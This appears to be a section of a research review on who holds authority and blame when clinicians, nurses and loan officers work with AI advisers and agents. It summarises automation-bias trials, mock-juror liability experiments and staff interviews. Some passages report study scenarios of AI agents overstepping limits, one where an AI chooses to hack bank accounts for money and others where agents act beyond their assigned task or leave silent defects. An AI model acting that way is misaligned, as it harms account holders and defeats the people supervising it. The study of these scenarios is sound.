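The physicians in the trials above always had the final say. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) varied whether the physician or the AI committed to an answer first. It followed up *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which physicians did no better with a language model than without one, and worse than the model alone.

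Everett and colleagues gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group of 27 read the AI's analysis before writing their own, while the other 43 wrote theirs first and then saw the AI's. In both groups, the system then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and the physician could discuss the case with it.

The physician-first group scored 75% using conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's answers. The AI-first group scored 85%. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, with a confidence interval of 1.1% to 16%. After physicians in the other group saw the AI's answers, their scores on those decisions improved in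 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The order in which the physician and the AI answered also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent answer contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Having physicians answer first may protect their judgment from the AI's influence, but a hospital that wants two separate opinions also has to keep the physician's answer from the AI.

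Whether the AI should answer before the physician probably depends on which of them is more often right about the type of case, and a hospital may not know that in advance. The AI in this trial scored about 87% alone, so physicians who relied on it were usually relying on something better than their own first answer. Its answers contained no planted errors, and relying on it early could do much more harm if it were wrong as often as the AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

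### Second reviewers, orders to check and accountability

Psychologists tested shared responsibility in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes experiments in which students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

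In an experiment with 80 students, an automated aid did not flag 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that contradicted the instruments, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid was usually right.

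Skitka then varied who was responsible. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In the pairs, both students had to monitor the instruments, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about the errors people tend to make with automation and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

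Neither having a second person nor the word on the screen made a difference. Students who were required to verify the aid's instructions followed 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for students who were only allowed to verify them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the training about errors clearly helped. It reduced the figure to 2.59, but it did not help with events that the aid failed to announce. So a hospital policy that physicians "must independently verify" an agent's dose may not change much by itself.

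The experiment is only a weak test of whether people on a ward check less when they share responsibility. Two students caught no more than one, as would be expected if each checked less when paired. But Skitka also gave the second student 75 multiplication problems, so that student may have been too busy to help. Students in a laboratory also lose almost nothing if a simulated gauge goes into the red, so sharing responsibility for that loss changes almost nothing.

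Better evidence for the prediction comes from a questionnaire given after the experiment with 80 students. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility had missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, the students answered after making the errors, so those who had done badly had a motive to say that the aid was in charge.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who already felt accountable did better. But careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with, so hospitals can't assume that telling staff they are accountable would produce the same feeling.

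*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* is more encouraging. Fifty-two students identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the gap disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Perhaps the professional pilots already felt so responsible that holding them accountable added little, while the students felt less responsible to begin with.

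None of these experiments varied the AI's error rate widely enough to test whether reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance for pathologists in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell with AI assistance in 32 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the AI's error. If the rarity of errors had made pathologists stop checking, more of the 120 might have lowered accuracy. But some of those errors may have been obvious, and the pathologists might have got other cases wrong even without the AI. A proper test would give similar pathologists the same slides, with the AI wrong 2% of the time for one group and 20% for another.

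### Supervising agents that act

Almost all of these results concern AI systems that give advice. Even CORA, which some medical definitions count as an agent, couldn't order a drug. In three experiments from 2026, people were in charge of agents that carry out tasks, but none of the agents treated patients or lent money.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. In the checking model, effort is the scarce resource, but these people made an effort and checked the wrong things.

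*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People who saw the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a screen that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this screen, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A bank that judged such a screen by asking its staff whether it helped would be misled.

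*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) varies authority more directly. All participants supervise an assistant through the same simulated day. Some must approve every action, some answer only when a model decides to ask them, and some write four standing rules beforehand. The experiment records separately whether an action went beyond the assigned task and whether the participant wanted to be asked first. For example, booking a requested airport ride is part of the task, but a user may still want to see the booking first. An experiment on an oncology ward would need the same distinction, because an oncologist who holds a dose that the agent was entitled to file may be exercising a right the hospital gave her. It would be wrong to count every such hold as a harmful override.

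### Lending decisions and working shifts

In finance, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field experiment by Yang, Bauer, Li and Hinz on human–AI collaboration and investment decisions. In lending experiments, unlike vignettes, the right answer often never becomes known. Suppose an algorithm approves 100 loan applicants and a loan officer rejects ten of them. If nine of those ten would have repaid, nine of her overrides were mistakes, but the bank can't see them because the rejected applicants never received loans. To measure her harmful overrides, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people she rejected.

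The medical experiments use cases with known correct answers, but they don't reproduce most of the conditions of a working day. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations given to physicians in the flawed-advice group were wrong. So were 30% of the suggestions in the main set of mammograms, compared with about 2% of those from the pathologists' AI. Frequent errors give people reason to be suspicious, so the experiments may overstate how many errors a reviewer would catch after months with a reliable system. They could also understate it, because researchers who plant errors may choose unusually convincing ones.

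Physicians given 75 minutes for six cases have about twelve minutes for each, with no phone ringing and no other patient waiting. The physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* couldn't question the model because they read recommendations the researchers had generated beforehand. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial in Pakistan, lists extended shifts and falling vigilance among the factors that could lead physicians to accept bad advice. On a ward, a doctor can also reduce errors by, for example, examining the patient again, repeating a blood test or asking a colleague.

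*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as reliance, acceptance and accuracy on the AI's own task often miss whether the AI was useful to clinicians. For instance, a nurse might reject a sepsis alert but check on the patient because of it and find them bleeding. An experiment that scored only the nurse's response to the alert would record a correct override and miss the benefit to the patient.

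## Experiments on blame and trust after an error

Few participants in those experiments had to answer to anyone for a mistake. A doctor may have to answer to a court, where a patient's lawyer can fault her either for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. If jurors found both arguments equally convincing, neither following the AI nor overriding it would be safe. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking members of the public to read a short malpractice case and judge it as a juror would.

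### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its two invented cases. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, the radiologist misses an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later dies.

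According to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 652 people judged the brain case and 682 judged the chest case, which involved cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient by answering no.

| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
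|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When radiologists missed an abnormality that the AI had found, mock jurors sided with the patient much more often than when the radiologists had no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the cancer case. When the AI missed the abnormality too, jurors sided with the patient about as often as when there was no AI. But following a wrong AI was still not safe, since at least half of the jurors sided with the patient unless they knew how rarely the AI missed anything.

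The mock jurors seem to have treated the AI's false alarms as a reason to excuse the radiologist, which is odd. If half of the alarms are real, an alarm means an even chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to look again. The false alarms made little difference in the cancer case, where chance could easily explain a drop of under six points in groups of about 136 people.

Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an older explanation from Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a radiologist who missed it. An AI's alarm might persuade jurors in the same way that the bleeding was visible. If so, an alarm from a human colleague would hurt the radiologist's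 case just as much, but none of the five versions included one.

Whatever the reason, the radiologist learns to agree with alarms. Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to undergo extra scans and suffer anxiety as a result. The nurse at UC Davis who followed a sepsis alert against her own judgment had a similar incentive. This incentive also directs a radiologist's attention to the scans that the AI has already flagged, although her independent judgment is most useful on scans where the AI has missed something.

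### Physicians who choose a dose

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 to judge a physician in a hypothetical case. The physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version.

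The participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with a higher score meaning less risk of liability. They did not give a verdict, so the study has no equivalent of Bernstein's percentages. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. The table gives the average ratings and the number of people in each analysis.

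| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose on the AI's advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

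When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the first group of Americans found it slightly more reasonable for the physician to give the patient five times the usual amount than to refuse. This did not fit legal scholars' warning that physicians would expose themselves to lawsuits by accepting unusual advice, because malpractice law favours standard care. However, no expert witness had told the participants what that dose might do.

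In 2020, physicians who gave a dose the AI had recommended were rated about 1.2 points higher than physicians who gave the same dose without its recommendation. This was true of both doses, and the increase was nearly twice as large as the increase from choosing the standard dose. In 2023, the AI's recommendation raised ratings among Americans by only 0.4 points. They may have become less impressed by AI, but the second study also worded its question a little differently, so the two sets of ratings aren't strictly comparable.

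The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians were the most lenient group and rated accepting the AI's advice equally highly whichever dose it recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are equivalent in all three of their groups, but their test allows for differences of up to half a standard deviation. Among the German physicians, the true difference could be as large as two-thirds of a point in favour of accepting.

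### Where the studies disagree

Both experiments suggest that people judge a physician more harshly for overriding an AI that was right than for agreeing with one that was wrong. Their results differ on whether agreeing with the AI protects her. Tobia and colleagues conclude that accepting standard advice reduces her risk, but none of their physicians worked without AI, so the experiment may have measured a penalty for disagreeing rather than a benefit from agreeing. Bernstein's study did include a radiologist without AI, and agreeing with the AI gave no clear protection unless the mock jurors knew that it rarely missed anything.

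The tasks also differ in that a physician choosing a dose can appeal to standard care, but a radiologist who misses a bleed can't. This may be why the physician had more freedom to disagree with nonstandard advice, at least in the later study.

In every version of both experiments, the physician clearly had the final say. The researchers varied whether an AI was present, what it recommended and whether she agreed, but not whether people knew who had the authority to decide. The results therefore can't show whether unclear authority would increase the blame or shift it to someone else.

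They also cover only what happens after a patient has been harmed. Suppose that following the AI would harm ten patients and overriding it would harm five, and that every case went to trial. At the rates for the brain bleed, the radiologist would lose five cases by following the AI and fewer than four by overriding it. A doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong may therefore be safer overriding it, even though the doctor would be more likely to lose a case over any one mistake.

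Courts also differ from these experiments in that jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other. Jurors who misunderstand the facts still vote, whereas Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The researchers found the same pattern with everyone included. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers on both sides negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

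Bernstein's group later tested a way for radiologists to disagree with AI with less legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist looked both before and after seeing it.

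The second radiologist missed the same bleed twice, so people must have been more lenient towards her for some reason other than accuracy. Perhaps they thought she had been more careful, or had made up her own mind, but the researchers did not test the reasons. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the bleed too, according to AJMC (2026). A hospital can't assume that the order jurors prefer is best for patients. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better, if anything.

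### Dividing the blame

The mock jurors could find only for or against the doctor. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts and takes money, then scored the blame of several parties separately, each from 0 to 100.

When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user an average score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user received 50 and the AI 74. The scores barely changed when the AI also decided for itself that it wanted money, with the user still receiving 49.

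That is the closest this study comes to an agent acting without approval, but no version included an approval step. The user's request also changed from criminal to innocent, which would probably have reduced the blame whatever the AI did. A better test would keep the innocent request and the loss the same in three versions. In the first, the agent would ask before moving money and the user would approve. In the second, the agent would skip a required approval. Only the third would test unclear authority, because nobody would have told the user or the agent whether approval was necessary.

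People judged humans more strictly than software for the same conduct. When the researchers swapped the roles so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, the person again received about 87, and the AI 57. This is consistent with the worry that a clinician will take more of the blame than the system she works with, although a nurse following a protocol is in a very different position from a thief.

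Adding parties to the story reduced the blame on the user. Carro and Lagnado introduced a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. Participants held the developer strongly responsible and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. Describing the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, also reduced the blame on the user. A user who had asked only for money received a rating of 28 instead of 50 for the same behavior. Most of the blame went to the two pieces of software, which can't compensate anyone.

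Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, came closer to varying authority. They gave 300 young adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating evidence. In the first, the AI only organised documents and a human reviewer made the recommendation. In the second, the AI made the recommendation, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the third, the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the AI's output.

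On a seven-point scale, the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8. The AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered. Each account also made the reviewer's role plain, so the accounts varied the reviewer's authority but not how clear it was. The surviving records don't show how the survey software assigned people to the accounts, which is another reason for caution.

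Still, Liu and Li's participants blamed the reviewer less when the reviewer had less control, which is the opposite of what Elish's moral crumple zone predicts. One explanation is that Liu and Li told them exactly how little the reviewer could do. Newspaper readers in 1979 did not know what the operators at Three Mile Island could see on their instruments. People may blame the nearest person mainly when they don't know how much control that person had. If so, an accurate account of the person's role would help them after an accident.

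Managers sometimes blame the software for an error. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls that Stanford Medical Center gave early Covid-19 vaccines to only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, and that its leaders blamed "very complex algorithms". Joo found in experiments that people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind, and may then hold the humans involved less accountable, as Carro and Lagnado report.

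Blaming the software does not necessarily protect the employer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in research summarised by the University of Cambridge, compared reactions to medical accidents with and without AI. People held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved, and said they would be more likely to complain or sue. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked actively with the AI instead of just relying on it. The studies varied whether AI was used and how involved the physician was, but a physician who visibly reviews the AI's advice may also make it clearer who decided.

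People's expectations also depend on whether they are asked who should prevent an error or who should answer for it. In a survey of 500 people reported in *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, more than 80% would hold the mental health professional responsible for an error made while working with AI. But when asked who must ensure that the program is safe, 46% chose the company that made it and only 27% chose the professional. Many of them would apparently hold the professional responsible for a failure that they thought the company should have prevented.

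### Trust in doctors and financial advisers

Using AI can reduce people's trust in a doctor even when nothing goes wrong. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* reports that in January 2025, researchers showed 1,276 US adults fictional advertisements for physicians. Participants rated physicians who advertised their use of AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than those who did not mention it. This was true even when the AI did only administrative work, which suggests that people were not just objecting to software making medical decisions.

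These participants penalised doctors for using AI, while the mock jurors penalised doctors for disagreeing with it. The two reactions can be consistent, because choosing a doctor is different from judging one who missed the bleed despite the AI's warning. Doctors who advertise an AI tool could therefore lose patients, and could still lose a lawsuit if they override it.

The advertisements varied whether the doctor mentioned AI and what the AI was for, so they can't show whether patients would have been happier with a statement that the doctor makes every decision. Some patients do want that assurance. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one told a focus group that "Responsibility must not be left unclear" and that there had to be a physician behind the decision. A planned Romanian experiment, *From Assistance to Autonomy*, will test whether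 people find AI in facial surgery less acceptable as it becomes more autonomous, though the amount of autonomy is separate from whether patients know who is in charge.

Distrust of AI may partly be distrust of the hospital using it. In the University of Michigan's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*, 65.8% of adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who trusted the system more overall were also more likely to believe it would protect them from harm by AI. The survey is from 2023, according to Scimex's *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely*, and opinions may have changed since. People who report low trust won't necessarily change doctors, especially if the only nearby hospital uses the same software.

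Customers of automated financial advice can easily see a loss but often can't tell whether an error caused it. Tobia and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people turn against algorithms in forecasting tasks, particularly after seeing them make mistakes. If investors react the same way, they might abandon a sound system after an ordinary fall in the market. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a financial loss as outsiders and did not have to decide whether to keep an account.

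To test the effect of authority, researchers could give investors the same bad trade and the same loss, and vary only whether the software, a named adviser, or somebody the bank couldn't identify had approved the trade. They could measure the investors' attitude by asking how much they still trusted the bank, and a brokerage could also count how many moved their money.

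## What clinicians, nurses and managers report

Many clinicians expect to answer for an AI agent's mistakes even if they had no part in its decision. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. They recruited volunteers through requests sent to 30 clinics and departments, professional contacts and referrals, so participants may have been unusually interested in AI. Agents were not yet in routine use where participants worked, so the interviewer described one at the start, and most of what participants said about agents was prediction.

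One physician expected that "in the end it's still me who is responsible", even if the system had made the decision. The nurses talked more about practical consequences, saying that a patient harmed by an agent would complain to them and they would have to deal with it, whoever had made the decision.

Mache and colleagues, rather than their participants, call this mismatch an "accountability gap". It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The German clinicians expected to be held responsible themselves but doubted that they would have enough control over the agent to deserve it, which is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone. Liu and Li's results suggest that the clinicians may be too pessimistic about being blamed, at least where a patient's family knows how little control the clinician had.

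The interviewees disagreed about how an agent would affect their authority. One physician feared that as the system decided more, "you slowly lose control over your own work". Others expected to become supervisors, handling exceptions and checking results. Most were fairly comfortable with an agent that scheduled appointments or wrote documentation, but more worried about one that acted when the right treatment was uncertain.

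One nurse expected that she would never be fully "done", because the agent would keep running after her shift and she would still wonder whether she needed to step in. Nurses already hand over their patients at the end of a shift. If they do not also hand over the agent's unfinished work, the nurse who has gone home may feel responsible for work that the nurse on duty doesn't know about.

### Nurses who would not let AI decide

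Intensive care nurses in Istanbul also thought that AI could not answer for a mistake, and concluded that it should not make decisions. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups held between April and June 2026 with 38 nurses from two hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including one in which the AI gives persuasive but misleading advice. Thirty-five of them had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, so this study is also mostly about what people imagine.

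Sengul and colleagues report that the nurses treated authority and accountability as inseparable. One said that a nurse who followed bad advice without questioning it would be at fault, and that "we cannot blame AI". Another said that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they would hardly follow software automatically. The nurses wanted to be able to delay or reject AI recommendations. Several would not trust robots to give medication or enter a patient's room unsupervised.

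Their principle would prevent the mismatch that the German clinicians expected, but it would also rule out some useful arrangements. For example, software that summons a rapid response team can't be held accountable for a false alarm, but a hospital can be held accountable for letting the software summon the team. Accountability and authority may not have to belong to the same person, as long as whoever delegates the authority stays accountable for doing so.

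The nurses' statements about checking are harder to accept at face value. One said she never applies anything she has not seen for herself. The nurses were 28 years old on average, and in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions swayed inexperienced radiologists most. A nurse might well do better because she can examine the patient again, which the radiologists couldn't do, but her confidence in a discussion doesn't show that she would.

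### Staff who already work with AI

People with experience of AI were less sure that responsibility belongs in one place. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one NHS trust (a public hospital organisation) in the English West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. They invited 58 people, selected by role and then through referrals. All the participants had some exposure to AI at work, such as software that reads scans or sorts blood cells. These were mostly advisory tools rather than agents.

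Twenty-eight of the 40 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it. At least 11 people gave both answers, which can be consistent, since a doctor can owe the patient an explanation while the developer owes part of the compensation. One doctor who signs the treatment orders wanted to know how much of the blame for bad advice would fall on the developers, and a developer wanted an agreed way to decide whether a wrongly prioritised patient was "a user error or an algorithmic fault", but neither had an answer.

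Clinicians also worried that logs of the AI's recommendations were not included in the trust's investigations of serious incidents. If so, an investigator might find the doctor's signature on an order but no record of the advice behind it, which would make it much easier to blame the doctor.

The study by Nouis and colleagues can't show reliably whether clinicians and administrators answered differently, partly because it gives two inconsistent counts of how many people held each role. They also warn that junior staff may have held back in focus groups with senior colleagues, so the authority gradient may have affected the research itself. In Finland, Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (*Bridging perspectives*, 2026) interviewed four doctors and five AI experts, selected for their experience with healthcare AI. Both groups considered responsibility important, but that doesn't show that they agreed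 on who has it.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes staff in Danish hospitals who use AI to help read medical images. When it was unclear who was responsible for a decision made jointly with the AI, they often judged the case themselves before consulting it. The article interprets this as a way to keep feeling in charge, and warns managers not to mistake it for resistance.

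That seems a reasonable response to being accountable, though the article doesn't say how many people were studied or how the researchers found them. It may not help patients, however, and Everett and colleagues' trial found no advantage in it. A department that measures only speed might also forbid the habit without realising that this changes who makes the decision.

INSEAD Knowledge describes another arrangement, common in triage and automated prioritisation, in which the AI in effect makes the decision and a person passes it on. That person can't protect their authority by judging the case first, because their judgment no longer affects the result.

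### Explaining a decision that the AI made

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *'Let Me Explain'*, studied people in that position over several years. Each researcher had been following a different organisation where senior management had introduced a predictive AI system to make decisions that experts used to make. Unlike the nurses in Istanbul, these experts had worked with the system. The researchers combined their studies when they noticed that the experts in all three organisations could not easily overrule the AI but still had to present its decisions to clients. They picked the cases for that similarity, so the study can't show how common the situation is.

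One of the three organisations was a German bank with about 135,000 employees, where the AI decided whether to approve loans. The researcher observed loan consultants at work and held 70 interviews and informal conversations with consultants and customers. The second organisation was a plant-breeding company, where the AI selected seeds and the researchers held 23 interviews. The third was the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm, where the AI selected job candidates and the researchers held 46 interviews and informal conversations.

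The experts tried to rebuild their authority by explaining decisions to their clients. Mayer and colleagues found that this worked when experts could learn what clients needed and adapt their explanations to it. Clients then understood the decisions better and were more willing to accept them. Experts who failed to adapt left clients with decisions they could neither understand nor endorse, and so lost standing. How experts went about explaining depended on whether clients saw the experts' knowledge as unique and whether experts had enough contact with clients to learn their needs.

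Management had made it fairly clear who decided, so authority was not, strictly speaking, unclear, but accountability was uncomfortably split. A loan consultant had to explain decisions made by a system that the bank's managers had chosen. To help consultants explain rejections, the system supplied one page of rules that only approximated how the AI made its decisions. A consultant could therefore give a customer an honest and convincing explanation that was not the real reason.

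Customers' acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a decision was right. Suppose the AI rejects a self-employed plumber's application because it misreads his irregular income. If the consultant explains the rejection badly, the plumber may complain, and somebody may find the error. A good explanation would strengthen the consultant's authority, but the plumber may then apply elsewhere without complaining, and the bank would be less likely to discover the error.

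### Shifts that staff could not change

The most direct dispute over who may overrule software concerns nurses' own working hours. HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company, uses a program called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals to forecast staffing needs 30 days ahead and schedule nurses. In *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report the AI Now Institute published in November, nurses described working with Timpani and other AI tools. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), an article on the report in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero.

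A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, referred to as Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change a schedule once the scheduling tool Timpani had published it. He said a team in Nashville controlled scheduling, and staff could reach that team only through the app. Nurses also described working six shifts in a row, having requests for days off ignored and, in one case, a dangerously understaffed intensive care shift. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) had reported complaints about ignored preferences and staffing at several HCA locations a month earlier.

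HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patient care requires it. It also claimed that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences, over millions of shifts a year. Even if that figure is right, 20,000 of every million preferences go unmet, so both sides could be telling the truth.

The two accounts of who can override Timpani may be compatible too. HCA described a right that belongs to nursing leaders and depends on patients' needs, so a nurse who has worked five days in a row and wants the sixth off might not qualify. Luke could also be wrong about what his managers are allowed to do. But if managers do have a right to override and a nurse on the ward has never heard of it, she won't know to ask them to use it when a shift is short. HCA could largely settle the matter by publishing how often each hospital changes a schedule, who changes it and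 how long that takes.

AI Now Institute has a position in this argument. Its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls its healthcare research "action-oriented" and lists worker dignity among its concerns. All the nurses it heard from belong to National Nurses United, a union that has protested against HCA's partnership with Palantir, the data company that helped build Timpani. HCA objects that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the program's effect. Wells and Park accept that they can't tell how common these experiences are. Their report opens with Susan, a fictional composite of nurses, who spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system. Her story shouldn't count as another case.

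Small, partisan samples can still show that something happens. Luke's account is specific enough for HCA to check, and the company's general reply did not address whether anyone at his facility had ever changed a schedule. The cause is harder to establish, because Wells and Park themselves blame cost-cutting for hospital staff shortages. A manager with full authority over the schedule still can't fill an intensive care shift if the hospital employs too few nurses.

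A nurse in Nevada said his hospital had replaced the staff who sat with patients at risk of falling. One worker monitored these patients remotely instead, and the nurse believed this worker was in Oregon, watching patients at five facilities. He did not know how many patients the worker was watching in total, so he could hardly judge how much he should still watch his own patients himself.

### What financial firms and management experts report

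Surveys in finance have focused more on how much firms' software decides than on which staff can stop it. In a survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in November 2024, UK financial firms reported that 55% of their existing uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The figures are now two years old, and firms may have installed agents since then.

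These figures also count uses rather than decisions, so a fraud filter that blocks thousands of payments a day counts the same as a program that three analysts open once a week. A firm may honestly describe a lending system as supervised because an officer signs every loan. The 2% therefore measures formal authority, and software may have real authority over a much larger share.

*MIT Sloan Management Review* surveyed a panel of AI experts, and 69% said that agents need new management approaches, while 25% disagreed. The magazine chose the panellists for their expertise, so the percentages don't describe managers in general. It also asked them what firms should do, not about agents they had supervised.

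There is a good case that AI agents don't create a new problem of authority. An agent can't be accountable, so the people who deploy it remain accountable, as they are for any other system. Firms already know how to set limits, separate duties and name a supervisor. The controls that Knight Capital lacked in 2012 were not new even then.

The majority can reply, as DeBardeleben does, that existing management methods assume an employee who has a job to lose. An agent may also complete a hundred actions before its supervisor reads about the first. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. A spending limit is an old idea, but a weekly report is too slow for a manager to enforce one on software that acts within seconds.

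### Where staff and managers differ

Managers tend to describe who is allowed to override an AI system, while nurses describe the consequences they face for overriding it. An administrator at the NHS trust told Nouis and colleagues that the hospital logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, and investigates both the algorithm and "user behavior" when errors are consistent. This is a sensible safety measure to an administrator, but a nurse could read it as a warning that each override goes on her record.

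Black Book Research, a commercial survey firm, polled 202 US nurses in August 2026, most of whom used AI at work. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 56% said that managers treat its output as objective even when it lacks context, and 51% said that their employer uses data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

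With 202 respondents, the 38% has a margin of error of about seven points, and the error could be larger if dissatisfied nurses were more likely to answer. The survey asked only nurses, so their managers may disagree with the description. But nurses could expect punishment even from a manager who has never punished an override, and that expectation determines whether they speak up.

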